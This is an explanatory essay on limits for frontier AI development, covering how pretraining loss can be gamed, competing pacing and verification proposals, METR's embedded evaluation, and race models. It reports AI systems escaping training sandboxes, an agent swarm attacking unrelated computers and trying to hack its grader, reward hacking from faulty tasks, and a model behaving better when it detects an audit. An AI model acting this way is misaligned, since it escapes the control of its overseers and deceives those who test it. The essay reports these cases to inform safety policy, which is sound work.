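A developer can easily raise a model's measured loss. Suppose it adds a useless token to the model's vocabulary, always gives that token a probability of 10 percent, and scales every other probability down to 90 percent of its former value. The loss on each correct token then rises by −ln 0.9, or 0.105, so a model with a loss of 0.70 measures 0.805. At OpenAI's recent pace, this would hide about eight months of progress. The developer can discard the useless token whenever the model is in use, so the model performs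 as well as before. Ivanov gives a more extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite if the test text contains a Z, but it can be as capable as any other model.

An inspector with access to the model would notice tricks as crude as these. Kaplan's examples would be harder to object to, because developers might have honest reasons for all of them:

- changing how the size of the training steps shrinks toward the end of pretraining
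- adding extra training goals, or using a method such as text diffusion that doesn't directly minimize the loss
- leaving a mismatch between the format of the test text and the format the model is used to

Each of these can raise the loss without making the model worse after reinforcement learning. Even if no developer cheated, the limit would favor the method with the higher loss when two methods produced equally good products.

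Kaplan's objection is mainly that a company can raise its pretraining loss with almost no harm to itself, since customers don't pay for the loss and employees don't use it in their work. To lower its capability score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the tests, and Kaplan thinks auditors would be more likely to catch the lie. The loudness meter has a similar advantage over pretraining loss because it measures the recording that listeners will hear. Measuring pretraining loss is more like measuring a mix before the mastering engineer has limited it.

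Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it must be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures are easier to game, but agreed that a developer could easily sabotage the result on a known text on purpose. A secret or newly chosen test text would help against that sabotage, but not against the useless token or training choices that raise the loss on every text.

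### Would a limit favor riskier training?

Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to train smaller models and then apply much more reinforcement learning to them. Companies might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage, where it would not count toward the limit.

Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks. If even one task has faulty scoring, intensive training can teach the model to pursue the score instead of what its developers wanted, an example of Goodhart's law within a single model. 机器之心 reports that faulty tasks contributed to some recent alignment incidents. Kaplan argues that models with stronger pretraining tend to generalize better from training meant to make them behave well.

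In support, Kaplan published results from automated audits of four Claude models that went through later training together, where a lower score means less misaligned behavior. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. The order fits Kaplan's argument, but Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognize a test, so it may have behaved better only because it detected the audit. A fairer test would compare two equally capable models, one with strong pretraining and little reinforcement learning and the other with weak pretraining and a lot of reinforcement learning. The four audited models differ in size, so their scores can't be used to tell how that comparison would turn out.

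Lowering the loss also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that as the loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out a chain of thought, which leaves monitors less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier Claude models at controlling its chain of thought on request. Kaplan concedes all this but expects monitoring models to improve as well, and considers unrestrained reinforcement learning the greater danger. Pachocki gives more weight to the risk of losing readable reasoning, which is why the milestone in Pachocki's example is a better monitor. The evidence in the two essays doesn't settle which risk is larger.

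### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement:

- a capability score for the finished model, such as the Epoch index
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that work people still take part in

The last item is closest to what Kaplan most wants to prevent, AI that improves itself without human oversight. It is also the hardest to reduce to a number that two companies would calculate the same way. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models.

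If a limit uses several measures, a developer can't get around it by making a model look weak on one of them. The capability score would reflect heavy reinforcement learning, and the loss would reflect unusually strong pretraining even before any further training. But using more measures also means more decisions about how to weigh them when they disagree, as they would have for GPT-4.5 and o3.

Developers also have some freedom in how they measure capability scores. In its comparison, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configuration available to the public. Fable 5.2 scored 3 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas the two are roughly tied on Epoch's own index. Under a limit, a company would instead be tempted to lower its own model's score, and could do so by testing it with less computation or weaker tools than its researchers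 use. A rule would have to fix those settings, as MLPerf's closed division does for hardware, before a limit of, say, 180 points could mean the same thing at both companies.

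## Agreeing on limits: incentives and verification among AI developers

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic calculated the same capability score in the same way, a limit based on it would not slow either company by itself. A developer that passed the limit while its rivals stayed below it could win their customers. In the game between two record labels, a label gains by going loud when the transfer *t* exceeds the cost *c*. An agreement can add a penalty *f*, but a developer pays it only if someone detects the breach, which happens with probability *q*. Passing the limit still pays whenever

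t − c > q × f

Suppose exceeding the limit is worth $10 billion to a developer after costs (an invented figure). If outsiders detect one breach in five, the penalty must exceed $50 billion to deter it. If they detect every breach, any penalty over $10 billion is enough. A common measure helps with detection (*q*) by settling what counts as a breach, but someone still has to check the measurements and someone has to impose the penalty. Streaming services needed no penalty because they could reduce the gain from loud recordings (*t*) themselves.

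### Altman and Brockman's successive limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity and want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

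The proposal doesn't give a value for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had gone slightly further on checking in an essay that called for developers to agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). MLPerf entrants already inspect each other's code, but only the code submitted for the benchmark. Under Pachocki's plan, rivals might have to see the models and methods that a developer most wants to keep secret.

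In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, the Canadian education writer Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Downes is right if each company judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if an outsider judges them.

Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. Their example is OpenAI's pause in September, which they say came "at a real competitive cost". On September 20, an AI agent in a training sandbox, a closed testing environment, used a gap in the network filtering to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused the training and evaluation of its latest models, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). OpenAI abandoned that training run and planned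 a new one with stronger measures against such behavior. This was the company's second pause in three months. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, had reported the first in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox.

The pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes stop without an agreement, at least after an accident. They are weaker evidence of how much it will give up, because OpenAI delayed future models but kept ChatGPT and its paid services for programmers running, which protected its current income. Constantin reports no estimate of the cost. Earlier in September, Altman had talked to staff about a joint voluntary pause with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult. No joint pause seems to have followed.

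### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

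Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and its training process as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

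The first step has a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other AI developers.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but thinks liability isn't enough, partly because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so liability deters the largest risks least.

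Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would benefit the leader most, so Anthropic's support for one is weak evidence that it is making a sacrifice. But Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies would be kept in weaker positions, also responded favorably. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic keeps racing while it calls for pacing. Amodei acknowledges a tension, since a leading company can do more to move others toward safer practices but also speeds up the whole field.

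### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

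The accord sets no limit on capability or speed, so a company could comply with it fully and advance as fast as before. Its closest equivalent in television is the certificate a network gives a cable company, which covers procedures as well as results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could later include a common measure.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirement. Basu notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that the accord leaves room for later laws. The signatories and officials already disagree about what comes next. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as complete.

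| | Altman and Brockman | Amodei | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would limit | Capability relative to people | The rate of progress, especially through self-improvement | Nothing directly |
| Who measures | Presumably each developer | Each developer, with embedded evaluators | Each developer |
| Who checks | Nobody named; Pachocki suggests rivals | Embedded evaluators | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
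| Cost of a breach | None stated | Liability for harm, plus any penalty in a future law | None stated |
| Who is outside | Any developer that declines | For now, every company but Anthropic on the first step; China until the third | Everyone except six American companies |

### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, has tried something close to embedded evaluation. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

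METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the increase, perhaps 80 percent, to AI. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

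These ranges would make it hard to verify compliance with a speed limit. If a rule allowed progress at 1.5 times the earlier rate, Anthropic could be well within it or far beyond it, and even evaluators with unusually good access could not confidently tell which.

Readers also have to take much of the result on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider can't judge whether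 METR chose the right one.

METR's access revealed an estimate that the public version of Anthropic's report had obscured. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding 2 overall was plausible. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

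METR had no power to stop anything, but it was willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. The arrangement is still fragile because Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. A company that expected an unwelcome finding could refuse access in a way that a bank can't refuse its supervisor.

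### Capping computing power or delaying use

Commenting on Davidmanheim's post about OpenAI's proposal, Zach Stein-Perlman says he would rather cap computing power than capability. He argues that under a ban on overly capable models, companies could keep discovering better training methods, so capability could jump when the ban ends or if China steals the methods. He also doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that it is safe to resume. His second choice, after a cap on computing power, is a delay before companies deploy new models.

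Computing power is easier to cap than abilities, because chips and electricity are easier to count. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, so a cap on a company's total computing power would slow the search for better methods as well as the training of large models. A cap on each training run would have much less effect, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less computing power than the threshold in California's law.

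AI companies use the same chips for research and for serving customers. A cap on all of a company's computing power would cut its income, while a cap on research alone would require an inspector to tell the two uses apart. A fixed cap also restricts companies less as their methods improve. If efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a company could use the same chips to train a model that would originally have needed eight times the computation.

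Delays work differently, because a fixed delay hardly matters while progress is slow but prevents progress from becoming arbitrarily fast. Under a rule Anthropic adopted in November, it waits 14 days before using a new leading model to help improve later ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one generation takes 90 days to build the next, and that the time needed then halves with each generation. Ten generations would take about 180 days. With a 14-day wait after each one, they would take about 320. The later generations would each be ready within a few days but would still have to wait the full two weeks.

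That calculation assumes that work stops during the wait, but researchers could continue with the previous model, so the effect would be smaller. The delay also has to cover use inside the company. If it applied only to public release, a developer could keep using its best model to build a better one while customers waited, which is the kind of progress Amodei fears most. Inspectors could check a public release date from anywhere, but they would need the company's internal records to check when its researchers began using a model.

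### A race in which information adds danger

Any of these limits requires developers to reveal more about their models, which could itself make a race worse. The best-known argument for this is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race to build the first powerful AI. Their assumptions are simple:

- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum. In the example below, the maximum is 1.
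- Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins the race.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
- A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others. The number *e*, called enmity, is 1 if losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.6, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5. A team that cut its safety to 0.49 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 51 percent, but its chance of winning without a disaster would fall slightly, from 0.5 × 0.5 to about 0.51 × 0.49, so it would be worse off. Team A wins, with a 50 percent chance of disaster.

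If each team knows only its own capability, each does best with a safety level of half that capability. A chooses 0.4 and B chooses 0.3. A wins again, by 0.4 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent.

Now suppose both capabilities are public. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its result would be 0.3. B would then choose a safety level of 0.29, because that would beat A and give B a 29 percent chance of a safe win instead of a certain loss. A can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.2, its lead over B, so that B can't win even with no safety. The chance of disaster is then 80 percent. In general, the highest safety level the leader can sustain is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

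The effect reverses when one team is much more capable than the other. The table gives the chance of disaster for the example, for a more unequal pair, and on average over all possible capabilities.

| What the teams know | 0.8 against 0.6 | 0.9 against 0.2 | Average, *e* = 1 | Average, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 60% | 55% | 67% | 56% |
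| Both capabilities | 80% | 30% | 67% | 42% |

Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. Under their formulas, complete ignorance is the safest condition in every average here, but no real developer is ignorant of its own models. When teams already know their own capabilities, learning a rival's adds no danger on average if enmity is 1 and reduces danger if enmity is 0.5, but it is dangerous when the race is close. Lower enmity reduces risk in every row, and adding teams increases risk. With five teams, full enmity and public capabilities, the average risk is 83 percent.

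Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager took a more favorable view of sharing information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, a lead improves a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They call a race decisive if a small lead improves that chance a lot, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities makes close rivals compete harder and distant rivals relax. The second effect is usually larger, so disclosure usually lowers the risk. But if a rival can copy what it learns, disclosure removes the leader's advantage and, in a sufficiently decisive race, raises the risk.

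Both models describe a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and several profit at once. In both models, safety work only slows a team down. OpenAI's abandoned training run fits that assumption, but safer systems may also attract customers, which is why Amodei hopes for what he calls a race to the top.

### What to publish

Disclosure is most dangerous in a close race, and Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be in one. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were 3 points apart on Anthropic's version of the capability index. The companies would have known how close they were without the published figures, because anyone can test a released model. Scores and losses for unreleased models reveal more. In November both companies published the loss of a model that customers could not yet use, and a rival that sees it is behind might cut its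 safety testing to catch up.

Neither model includes the main benefit of such figures, which is that an agreement can't work without them. If developers can't tell whether a rival has passed a limit, each has reason to assume that it has. As a compromise, an evaluator could see the exact figures and publish only whether a company is within the limit. Other developers would then know that a rival was complying, but not how close it was to the limit.

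Methods call for more secrecy than results because a rival can copy a method. A loss figure shows roughly how good a model is but gives little help in building one. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions matches the exception that Emery-Xu and his colleagues found, and it is reasonable, but a company also has a commercial interest in calling evidence confidential. Only the evaluator can tell whether the company has hidden more than it needed to. A second evaluator with the same access could at least check the first one's judgment.

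### Antitrust

American competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay better products could be treated as one. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled that year without admitting guilt and promised not to make such agreements. Unlike the carmakers, who slowed a technology that protected the public, AI developers would be slowing one that may endanger it, but good intentions are not a reliable defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

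Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Companies can share a method of measurement and still compete, as they do with MLPerf, and a company can decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. A joint promise to stay below a loss of 0.70 would be much legally riskier, and private meetings to compare unreleased models could make it look worse. The White House accord encourages meetings on standards, but a president's approval doesn't by itself exempt companies from the Sherman Act.

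Congress could grant an antitrust exemption or impose the limit itself, as it did when it made the television industry's loudness guide mandatory. A legal limit would also bind companies that refused to join an agreement. Altman and Brockman argue that competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power, so an exemption would need to be narrow enough that companies could not use it to fix prices or keep out new rivals.

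An American law would still not bind Chinese developers. Amodei favors seeking cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which each could use to learn about an accident but not to measure the other's models.
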